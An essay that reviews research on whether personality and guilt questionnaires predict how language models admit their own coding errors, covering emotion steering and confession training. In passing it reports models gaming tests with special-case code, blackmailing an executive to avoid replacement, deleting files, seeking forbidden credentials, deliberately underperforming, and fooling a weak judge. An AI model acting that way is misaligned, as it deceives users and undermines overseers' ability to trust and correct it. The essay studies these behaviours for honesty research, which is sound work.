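Models can often identify what a questionnaire item measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make their answers look more coherent than their behaviour. The researchers gave eight open models long and short questionnaires on personal values and the Big Five personality traits. They then measured how likely each model was to write certain replies to 104 real requests, such as one asking whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

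Each request came with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. Their ratings showed which replies appealed to people with a particular value or trait. For each request, Song and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of a model writing the replies linked with a trait. The model's score on the trait was the mean of those averages over all requests with at least one such reply.

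For each model, the researchers ranked the values and traits by questionnaire score and by this score, and correlated the rankings.

| Comparison | Ten values | Five personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire with short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire with reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire with reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Rankings of only five traits are noisy, and the correlation between the long personality questionnaire and the replies ranged from −0.50 to 0.90 across individual models. On average, though, two questionnaires agree with each other far better than either agrees with the replies. Among people who rated the replies, questionnaire scores helped predict which ones a person would identify with, so the mismatch isn't simply because the replies are unrelated to the questionnaires.

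Song and colleagues traced part of the gap to the wording of the items. When they asked models whether an item measured a given trait, the models scored 0.69 to 0.83 out of 1 on the questionnaires but only 0.09 on the replies. An item about having "a forgiving nature" clearly refers to agreeableness, but advice about the cinema outing doesn't mention that trait.

The researchers then rewrote 84 items to hide their purpose. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the long personality questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewrite and 24% after it. Randomly assigned traits would explain about 9%. The drop for values items was smaller (53% to 43%) and not statistically significant. Agreement with the reply probabilities rose, so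 disguised items may be better predictors even though they are less consistent.

Post-training seems to strengthen the effect of obvious wording. In four pairs of models compared before and after post-training, the intended value explained 42% of the variation in answers to the original values items before and 61% after. For the disguised items, the share stayed at about 45%. Models apparently learned to answer recognisable items consistently.

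The GASP's items are very easy to recognise. In one, the respondent argues for a view and then realises it was wrong. A researcher could disguise this item by asking whether the respondent would take longer to give their first opinion in the next discussion, instead of whether they "would think more carefully before speaking". The researcher should then check that the new item is harder for models to identify, and that people's answers to it still agree with their answers to the original.

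Two features of the study limit what it shows about guilt. It measured the probability of a ready-made reply, which is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but the model had not done anything, let alone made an error. Song and colleagues also compared traits *within* each model. Even if a model's traits rank differently on the two measures, the models with the highest agreeableness scores could still give the most agreeable replies.

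### Stable profiles and anecdotes

A model's answers can identify it without predicting anything else about it. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, 157 items in all, five times in English and five times in Chinese. A classifier could name the model from one run's answers 81–83% of the time after training on the other runs, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained only on English answers, it still identified up to 78% of the Chinese ones.

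One of the seven questionnaires, an eight-item scale of *moral disengagement*, measures something close to self-blame style, namely how readily a person excuses wrongdoing, for instance by shifting responsibility to others. Most models scored low, but some differed noticeably, including two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models nearly always answered these items, but gave no usable answer to 27% of the items on emotional stability, even after five attempts. An externalisation scale might therefore have fewer missing answers than a scale about feelings.

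The "behavioural signatures" in the title are patterns in questionnaire answers. Shao and colleagues report no comparison of these patterns with other behaviour and say that one is still needed. The patterns could reliably identify a model without predicting whether it admits mistakes.

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, built a questionnaire for language models from the answers that models give. It splits the Pinocchio dimension into two scales. One covers warmth, absorption and meaning, and the other covers claims that developers often train models not to make, including claims of distress, flaws and harsh self-judgement. Scores correlated at 0.93 over eight months.

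The second scale has items on admitting flaws, but a model that denies having flaws in general might still report the leap-year test. The models that scored lowest on this scale endorsed its distress items at 0.19 (from 0 to 1) when answering as themselves and at 0.47 when simulating a person. Their low scores evidently reflect what they will say about themselves rather than what they can describe. Larger post-trained models also tended to score lower (the correlation between size and score was −0.42). If larger models notice more of their errors, the models that admit the fewest flaws on a questionnaire could also report the most errors in their work.

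Plisiecki and colleagues limit their claims to how models present themselves. They also cite another questionnaire designed for models, whose scores were reliable across 25 models but largely did not predict how raters judged the models' open-ended answers. Replacing human questionnaires with ones made for models may therefore not be enough to make scores predictive.

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposites, such as obedient and rebellious, and compared the ratings with real failures described in lawsuits and press reports. For example, nearly all the models called themselves knowledgeable, but lawyers were submitting court filings that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

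The contrast is striking, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict behavior. Nearly every model rated itself as having the trait, so the trait can't explain why some models fail more than others, and a news story doesn't show how often a model fails. The models in the news stories also aren't always the ones that rated themselves. Prama and colleagues cite the deletion of PocketOS's database as a case of an agent contradicting its self-image, but that agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the Claude models that rated themselves were Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

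### The case that scores do predict behaviour

Some researchers are more optimistic. Prama and colleagues cite studies in which models' profiles on the Big Five and on a test of "dark" traits predicted differences in their later behaviour. Jung and colleagues describe work by Gregory Serapio-García and others, who found that a personality test was highly reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models.

Serapio-García and colleagues created their sample by putting descriptions of different people in the prompt. This makes a positive result easier to get, because the same description can shape both the questionnaire answers and whatever the researcher compares them with. A model told that it is shy will describe itself that way and probably write shyly. Deployed assistants have system prompts too, and a developer has good reason to measure the character that the assistant's own system prompt produces.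 But that doesn't show that the questionnaire adds anything to reading the prompt, and in Han and colleagues' experiment the agreeable persona changed the answers much more than the behaviour.

A better argument for optimism is that the unsuccessful studies used the wrong predictors. Among Curtis's students, guilt about a specific kind of cheating predicted the intention to do it much better than any GASP subscale did. Nobody has given models a narrow scale about their own errors and compared the scores with how they report those errors. Jung and colleagues failed even with fairly well-matched tasks, which makes success less likely. But they studied prejudice, a subject on which developers train models especially hard to give approved answers, and broken tests may be a less sensitive subject.

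### How much a dozen models can show

Even if guilt-proneness does predict admission, a small study could easily miss it. Noise in both measures shrinks the correlation that a researcher observes:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the questionnaire and the behavioural measure. Statisticians call this effect *attenuation*. If the true correlation is 0.4, $\rho_x$ is 0.6 and $\rho_y$ is 0.7, the expected observed correlation is $0.4 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.7}$, or about 0.26. The score would then seem to account for 7% of the variation between models rather than 16%.

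A behavioural measure becomes more reliable with more sessions, just as a questionnaire does with more items. If models differ in their admission rates about as much as they did on OverclaimBench, and chance is the only source of noise, ten sessions per model give a reliability of about 0.4, thirty give 0.7 and sixty-five give 0.8.

The number of models is harder to increase. With $n$ models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds

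$$r_{\text{crit}} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

where $t$ comes from standard tables and is 2.23 for twelve models. The threshold is then 0.58. If the correlation to be found is 0.26, a twelve-model study has only about one chance in eight of a significant result. When it does get one, the observed correlation will be at least twice the size of the one it was looking for.

A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $r$ needs approximately

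$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3$$

This comes to 85 models for a correlation of 0.3 and 114 for 0.26. Testing many pairs of scores and behaviours also makes false positives more likely. If none of four scores were related to any of four behaviours, and the sixteen tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant correlation would be 56%.

These formulas assume that every model provides separate evidence, but models from one developer share data, methods and often an ancestor. Plisiecki and colleagues tested 206 open models from eleven organisations and found that belonging to the same series explained 16–22% of the variation in scores. Suppose that a study has 85 models in series of five, and that series membership explains 20% of the variation in guilt scores and 50% in admission rates. The effective number of models is about

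$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{85}{1 + (5-1)\times 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 61$$

Larger families or stronger resemblance would lower it further.

Similarities among models from the same company can also create a correlation that has nothing to do with guilt. On OverclaimBench, all three Claude models admitted gaps more often than any of the three GPT-5.6 models. Any trait on which Anthropic's models outscore OpenAI's will therefore correlate with admission across those six, even if the trait has no effect on admission. The evidence would be more convincing if the higher-scoring models *within* each company also admitted more.

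### A direct test

A direct test would give each model a self-blame questionnaire and then, in separate conversations, have it work through coding sessions. The model version and system prompt would be the same for both. Researchers would publish their predictions beforehand. Three of the scores below come from the GASP, and the fourth comes from externalisation items in the style of the TOSCA-3.

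| Score | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt–repair | High scorers more often tell the user about an error they have seen | They admit such errors no more often, or confess more in error-free sessions to the same degree |
| Shame–withdraw | High scorers more often leave a seen error out or deny it | They conceal such errors no more often, or are just as silent about failures they didn't cause |
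| Shame–negative self-evaluation | High scorers more often overcorrect | They retract, apologise and discard sound work no more than others after errors of equal severity |
| Externalisation | High scorers more often blame tools for their own errors | They do so no more often, or only because they mention faulty tools more in every session |

Scores on guilt–negative behaviour evaluation, the remaining GASP subscale, could also correlate positively with admission. But this is the same prediction as for guilt–repair, so the researcher should treat any result for it as exploratory. The first two predictions also overlap, because an agent that leaves an error it saw out of its report has by definition not admitted it. It would help to count denials separately from omissions, since withdrawal scores might correlate with only one of them.

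The questionnaire must not include items about the behaviour it is supposed to predict. Suppose an item reads, "You break a test. How likely are you to tell the user?" If models that answer 7 tell the user more often, they can forecast their own conduct, which is useful to know but isn't evidence about guilt. Two people who haven't seen the results could mark every item that mentions telling, reporting or hiding, and the researcher would leave those items out of the subscales. The original GASP guilt–repair items would stay in, because they are all resolutions for the future, but some items rewritten for coding agents might have to be left out. Each scenario should also appear in a private and a public version, to avoid the GASP's confound.

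The discarded items can still serve as a rival predictor. If developers can predict whether a model will report a broken test by asking it directly, and the guilt score does not improve the prediction, they do not need the guilt scale.

Four kinds of session would separate honesty from other habits:

1. The agent's edit breaks a test, and the failure appears in text the agent has read.
2. The agent's edit introduces a fault that only a hidden test can reveal.
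3. The agent makes no error.
4. A test was already failing before the agent began.

If models with high guilt–repair scores give more warnings in all four kinds of session, the scores probably reflect caution or talkativeness. A difference mainly in the first kind would be much stronger evidence that the scores predict what a model does after an error.

Capability and the wording of the instructions are the most obvious rival explanations. The researcher can measure capability by the share of similar tasks that a model completes, and can add "report any problems" to the instructions in a random half of the sessions. A regression then estimates each influence while holding the others constant:

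$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G_i + \beta_2 C_i + \beta_3 W_{ij} + u_{d(i)} + v_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that model $i$ admits a seen error in session $j$, $G_i$ is its guilt–repair score, $C_i$ is its capability, and $W_{ij}$ is 1 if the instructions ask for problems and 0 if they don't. $u_{d(i)}$ and $v_i$ allow for differences between developers and between models. The prediction is that $\beta_1$ is positive. If it falls to zero once $C_i$ is included, the explanation is that more capable models give both more conscientious answers and more complete reports. The researcher should also check whether $\beta_1$ has the same sign with and without the added instruction, since a score that predicts admission only when the user asks for problems is much less useful.

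The main obstacle is finding enough models, because there may not be 85 reasonably independent ones that can do serious coding work. Shorter tasks would allow the study to include smaller open models, but these may behave differently from the agents people rely on. With only twelve models, the study would have about a 74% chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.7, so it could test whether a guilt score strongly predicts honesty.

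Twelve models would be too few to settle a more modest claim. If they gave a correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.57 to 0.57, which includes every correlation Curtis found between the GASP and students' intentions to cheat. With 85 independent models, a correlation of zero would give an interval from −0.21 to 0.21, which would rule out a correlation of 0.3. The researcher should therefore decide in advance what size of correlation would be too small to matter, and treat a prediction as refuted only when the interval excludes anything larger.

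## Changing guilt-like states or training admission directly

Even a strong correlation between guilt scores and honest reports would not show that guilt makes models honest, because greater capability could raise both. An experiment that changes guilt within one model avoids this problem. Suppose a researcher strengthens a guilt-like state in a random half of an agent's coding sessions. If the agent mentions the broken leap-year test more often in those sessions, differences between models can't explain the increase, because the same agent worked in every session. The researcher would only need to check that the change didn't also affect how well the agent notices failures.

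A developer could also ignore guilt and train the model to report its errors. If that works, honest reports may not depend on a self-blame style.

### Building a direction for guilt

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a concept. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built their 171 emotion directions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four steps:

1. For each emotion word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who felt that emotion.
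2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal activity over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions, which left what was distinctive about that one.
4. They removed patterns that also accounted for much of the variation in emotionally neutral text.

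Leaving out the last step, the direction for guilt and the steering operation are

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{guilty}} - \bar{a}_{\text{all}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the model's activity at one token, $n$ is the typical size of that activity and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. At a strength of 0.5, the added push is half as large as the activity usually is.

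To test whether the directions affect choices, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

The directions also responded to messages that implied an emotion without naming it. The message for "guilty" came from a user who had missed their mother's birthday and gone to a party. Because the guilt was the user's, activity along this direction doesn't show whose guilt it concerns. *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that the model also has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. An experiment on admission should probably use the present speaker's representation, or it might only make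 the agent think that the user feels guilty.

### Desperation, calm and cheating

The steering result closest to error admission concerns coding tasks that could not be passed legitimately. In one, Claude had to sum lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its correct solution was too slow, so it wrote a shortcut that worked only for lists with a mathematical property that the test lists shared. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed. Across similar tasks, Anthropic found that steering towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

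Steering an early version of the model along the same two directions changed how often it blackmailed an executive who was about to replace it. One direction raised the rate from 22% to 72%, and the other cut it to 0%, according to Goldenberg and Gross (2026) in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*.

The change was not always visible in the model's writing. When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more often and wrote outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A researcher who looked for guilt only in an agent's wording could miss a state that was affecting its behaviour.

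Steering a model towards calm can make its conduct worse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes steering experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked to delete. Steering an earlier version towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made these actions more common, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. The negative emotions apparently made the model more likely to stop and think before acting. We therefore can't infer how guilt would affect admission just because guilt is unpleasant. It might make an agent recheck its edit, or it might act like desperation and lead the agent to hide the failure.

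The same system card describes a training task that involved deleting files, in which a bug left the model without a deletion tool. As the model considered emptying the files instead, a feature that the researchers labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, but the model emptied them anyway. (A *feature* here is a pattern of activity that tends to accompany one recognisable concept.) Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 also reports signs that the model is aware that some reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Internal recognition of wrongdoing evidently doesn't guarantee restraint, and it may not guarantee disclosure either.

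The strength of steering can matter as much as the direction. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made it search less, often because it refused and flagged the task as unsafe. Weakening the feature also made it search less, but only because the idea didn't come up. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour before stronger amplification suppressed it. Testing the effect of guilt at only one steering strength could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

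### An experiment nobody has run

Anthropic's summary of the emotion study reports how "desperate", "calm", "anger" and "nervous" affected misbehaviour, but it reports nothing about guilt and admission. No published experiment appears to have steered a model towards guilt or shame and then measured whether it volunteers its own errors.

Such an experiment would also need sessions without errors, to measure false confessions. Suppose that steering towards guilt raises admissions of real errors from 40% to 60%, and false confessions from 5% to 15%. Sensitivity ($d'$) would fall slightly, from 1.4 to 1.3, so the extra admissions would not show that the agent had become more honest. It would confess more readily but be no better at telling the user which sessions went wrong.

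It would also need a direction that represents guilt rather than the circumstances in which people feel it. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method of averaging stories can't separate the two. Stories about guilty characters usually include a misdeed, so the "guilty" direction may partly mean "someone here has done something wrong". Steering with it could then produce confessions by suggesting that an error had occurred. A researcher could reduce this problem by using pairs of stories that share the same misdeed but differ in whether the character feels guilty.

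Goldenberg and Gross object on more basic grounds. They think Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts, which affect its output as any other part of the context would. In people, they argue, an emotion changes attention, decision speed and motivation all at once, and guilt motivates repair. The difference matters to a user only if it changes the agent's behaviour. If the direction represents the concept of guilt and little else, steering might well make the agent write remorsefully without fixing or mentioning the broken leap-year test.

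### A passing state and a lasting tendency

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state of the assistant in the model's activity. The emotion directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase. Across a small set of messages chosen so that the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, activity at the end of the message correlated only 0.11 with activity just before the assistant began to answer. If Claude writes a story about a guilty thief, the "guilty" direction tracks the thief and may then return to tracking Claude.

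This doesn't rule out guilt-proneness in a model, because guilt-prone people don't feel guilty all the time either, but readily feel guilty when they have done something wrong. The equivalent in a model would be a consistently strong response to its own errors. A researcher could measure how much activity along the "guilty" direction rises when an agent reads that its own edit broke a test, subtract the rise when another agent's edit broke it, and repeat this over many sessions. This would give a score for guilt-proneness that doesn't rely on the model's self-reports, though any doubts about what the direction represents would also apply to the score.

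A state can also persist through the text of the conversation. The model can attend to earlier tokens, including its own apologies, and so track how the assistant seemed to feel ten messages ago. A new conversation without that text would start afresh.

### Guilt as a symptom

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, steered models towards guilt, which they treated as a symptom of depression. They trained a tool to find directions for twelve symptoms of depression and mania, arranged in opposing pairs such as guilt and lack of remorse, or low self-esteem and grandiosity. They tested twelve open models and report mainly on Qwen3-32B.

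In the first experiment, the model answered 30 questions about the symptoms in each of 50 rounds. For each question, it saw only its previous answers to the other 29, so it couldn't copy its last answer. The researchers steered one symptom for 25 rounds and then stopped. Other symptoms of the same disorder became active too, and many stayed active after the steering ended. Only the answers carried over from one round to the next, so they must have sustained these symptoms.

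The researchers then put steered models into two simulations. In one, another model asked for help, and the steered model could avoid it, apologise, help, tell a white lie or criticise. In the other, a game about collecting resources, the steered model's strategies included deceiving, cooperating, blaming itself and giving up. Guilt and depressed mood changed the model's decisions in similar ways. A third depressive symptom, a bias towards the negative, made the model apologise more, but also made it less helpful and more avoidant, deceptive and aggressive. If guilt has the same effects, steering towards it could increase both apologies and lies.

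These simulations differ from error admission because the steered model had not broken anything, so an apology gave the other model no new information. Guilt in depression is also often excessive, which makes this direction closer to ruminative guilt than to the wish to repair that the GASP measures.

Concealment may also change separately from other bad conduct. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), steering a model towards exploitative traits increased exploitation, grandiosity and aggression on a questionnaire, but had no effect on two deception items, one about letting a colleague take the blame and one about hiding a car's defect from a buyer. The same steering did make the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Still, a researcher who made a model more guilt-prone couldn't assume that it would conceal less.

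### Training a model to think badly of itself

Steering creates a state only while it is applied, but training can change what a model does in every later conversation. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions in each training set expressed one of six beliefs: that the speaker was worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

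The belief spread beyond the training material. On a questionnaire written by clinicians, models chose answers expressing the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on kinds of question they hadn't trained on. Some of these questions were about why events happened, which is close to measuring a self-blame style. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were also about three to six times as likely as those trained on "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously answered correctly.

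This is the closest anyone has come to the missing experiment. The training changed both questionnaire answers and behaviour, and the researchers predicted the effect on "I don't know" answers before testing it. The belief "I am incapable" is about the whole self, so it resembles shame more than guilt, and withholding a known answer resembles withdrawal. But the study compares two trained groups, so some of the gap could come from the "capable" models answering more readily. Withholding an answer is also different from hiding an error.

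A researcher could adapt the method to self-blame by training one copy of a model on guilty reactions to everyday mishaps, another on ashamed reactions and a third on neutral ones. None of the training text would mention reporting or hiding anything. All three copies would then take the GASP and work through coding sessions. If the guilt-trained copy scored higher on guilt–repair and also reported more of its real errors, without more false confessions, that would be much better evidence for a link between guilt–repair scores and admission than a correlation across a dozen models.

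### Rewarding the confession separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train admission directly. After a model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to write a second output, the *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer.

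*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and still keep what it gained by misbehaving. In the paper's example, a model faces a coding problem that it has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. The table adds an honesty reward to that example. It assumes that the honesty judge accepts a truthful report 80% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, and that each kind of success is worth 1 point.

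| What the model does | One combined reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem and reports truthfully | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |

With a combined reward, the task grader also reads the admission and gives no credit for the cheat. The model therefore scores 0.2 points lower if it admits the cheat than if it denies it. With separate rewards, the model keeps its 0.5 points for the task and gains 0.3 by admitting the cheat.

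However, a model that cheats and admits it gets more reward than one that makes an honest attempt. The separation removes the penalty for admission but doesn't discourage the cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. If the developer began to penalise the model for what it confessed, admission would lower its reward again.

A similar penalty occurs in real training. Feng and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards or penalises every part of an attempt according to the final result, so it tends to penalise accurate admissions of failure along with the failed attempts that contain them. This effect worked against reporting failure in all 517 relevant groups of attempts they examined. Shielding the report from the penalty raised admissions by 19 percentage points on average, though only in a pilot with three pairs of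 training runs.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check before training whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support. It also offers a training schedule that avoids this. The experiments used small open models, so the check may not work for the largest ones.

### How well confessions work

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 11% if the model broke instructions in 40% of cases, and 44% if it did so in 10%.

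Another test used a weak judge that the model could fool. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right, and the judge, which was bad at counting, often accepted these labels. During training, the model fooled the judge more often with its main answers. The same judge scored its confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. Barak and colleagues explain that admitting a wrong count is easy, and that checking an admission is easier than searching a whole letter for mistakes.

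Their follow-up traces the improvement to clearer confessions. Before training, the model more often wrote that it was *unsure* whether it had misbehaved, and after training it more often stated outright that it had failed an instruction because of the misbehaviour. This makes the confessions more useful, but the change could come from more thorough checking of its work as much as from greater honesty. Results worsened on one test, in which a model might deliberately answer badly because it had read that a high score would prevent its release. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not doing so to avoid a high score.

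OpenAI attributes almost all missed confessions to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or errors the model hadn't noticed. In a small reproduction by the blogger abhishuoza, using a model of about 8 billion parameters, honest confessions also depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. The confessions stayed honest under instructions to be dishonest, except under an explicit jailbreak (a prompt designed to override the model's training). Confession training would therefore do little to reveal the many coding errors that agents never notice.

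Simpler training can also carry over to new situations. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained a model to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. The model then tended to confess to hidden objectives in different tasks, even when instructed to conceal them. But *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (Chaurasia, Tan and Li, 2026) reports that this method makes models commit more factual errors on similar questions. This may be because half of the training conversations begin with a lie.

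### Admission without remorse

OpenAI's published confession about the letter contains no apology. It lists the word-count rule, marks it as not met and explains why. The training rewards accuracy and gives no credit for remorse, so a model can evidently learn to admit failures without expressing self-blame. Training admission directly might also be more dependable. Feng and colleagues' models used the phrase "Thanks for the question" erratically without a rule. When a marker in the prompt determined when to say it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A clear rule for reporting errors might be similarly stable.

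Self-blame could still play a part, because confession training might strengthen some guilt-like state. A researcher could check this by tracking the "guilty" direction while the model confesses. Guilt could also matter more when nobody asks for a confession. These confessions come in response to a request and don't necessarily reach the person affected, so a model might confess fully when its developer's system message asks and still tell the user only that the function is faster.

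A further objection is that a confession is another self-report, like the questionnaire answers that predict behaviour so poorly. Unlike a GASP item, which describes an imaginary event, a confession concerns a real one that someone can check against the log. But OpenAI's judge scores how accurate and well supported the confession appears, which doesn't require knowing what really happened. In terms of the table, admission earns more reward only while the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. This condition is easy to meet when the model has written a special case into the code to pass a test, because it can point to the line. Denial could earn more reward when the error is a subtle one that the judge would never find and might not understand. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might confess honestly only to the kinds of problems developers thought to ask about.

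### Owning a mistake without self-punishment

Developers can also describe the attitude they want a model to have towards its mistakes. *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the character Anthropic hopes to give its models. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the consequences of what it does, take ownership of its mistakes and try to learn from them, as an ethically mature adult would. The document adds that this doesn't require "excessive anxiety, self-flagellation, perfectionism, or scrupulosity". One reason it gives is that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse, because fear distorts their judgement.

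In the GASP's terms, this corresponds to high guilt–repair and low shame–withdraw, without the rumination that leads to overcorrection. An agent that followed it would report the leap-year test, fix it if possible and leave the other six files alone. The passage states an aim, so it isn't evidence that Claude behaves this way. It also makes questionnaire scores harder to interpret, because a model that has learned the document could match the recommended profile regardless of what it does after an error.

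Anthropic also wants to avoid Claude "masking or suppressing internal states it might have", including negative ones. In its summary of the emotion study, Anthropic explains that training a model not to express distress might leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to hide them, and that the model could then start concealing other things too. Similarly, a person who learns never to look upset about a mistake may find it easier not to mention the mistake.

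The evidence for this is indirect, because no study described here measured whether a model that had learned to hide distress went on to hide errors. A model steered toward "desperate" cheated while its text stayed composed, which shows that a state can affect behaviour without appearing in the text. Wu and colleagues also showed that narrow training on first-person reactions can spread to unrelated behaviour. But training can alter internal states as well as their expression. Training Gemma to respond calmly also lowered a measure of emotion inside the model, and post-training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the activity of the "gloomy" and "reflective" emotion directions and reduced that of "exasperated".

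A direct experiment would train one copy of a model to leave out expressions of distress and another to leave out some equally common but harmless phrase, then compare how often each reports that it broke a test. The constitution says that Claude might keep minor emotional reactions to itself in professional settings unless someone asks. An agent that omits "I am mortified" withholds nothing the user needs, as long as it still says which test it broke.
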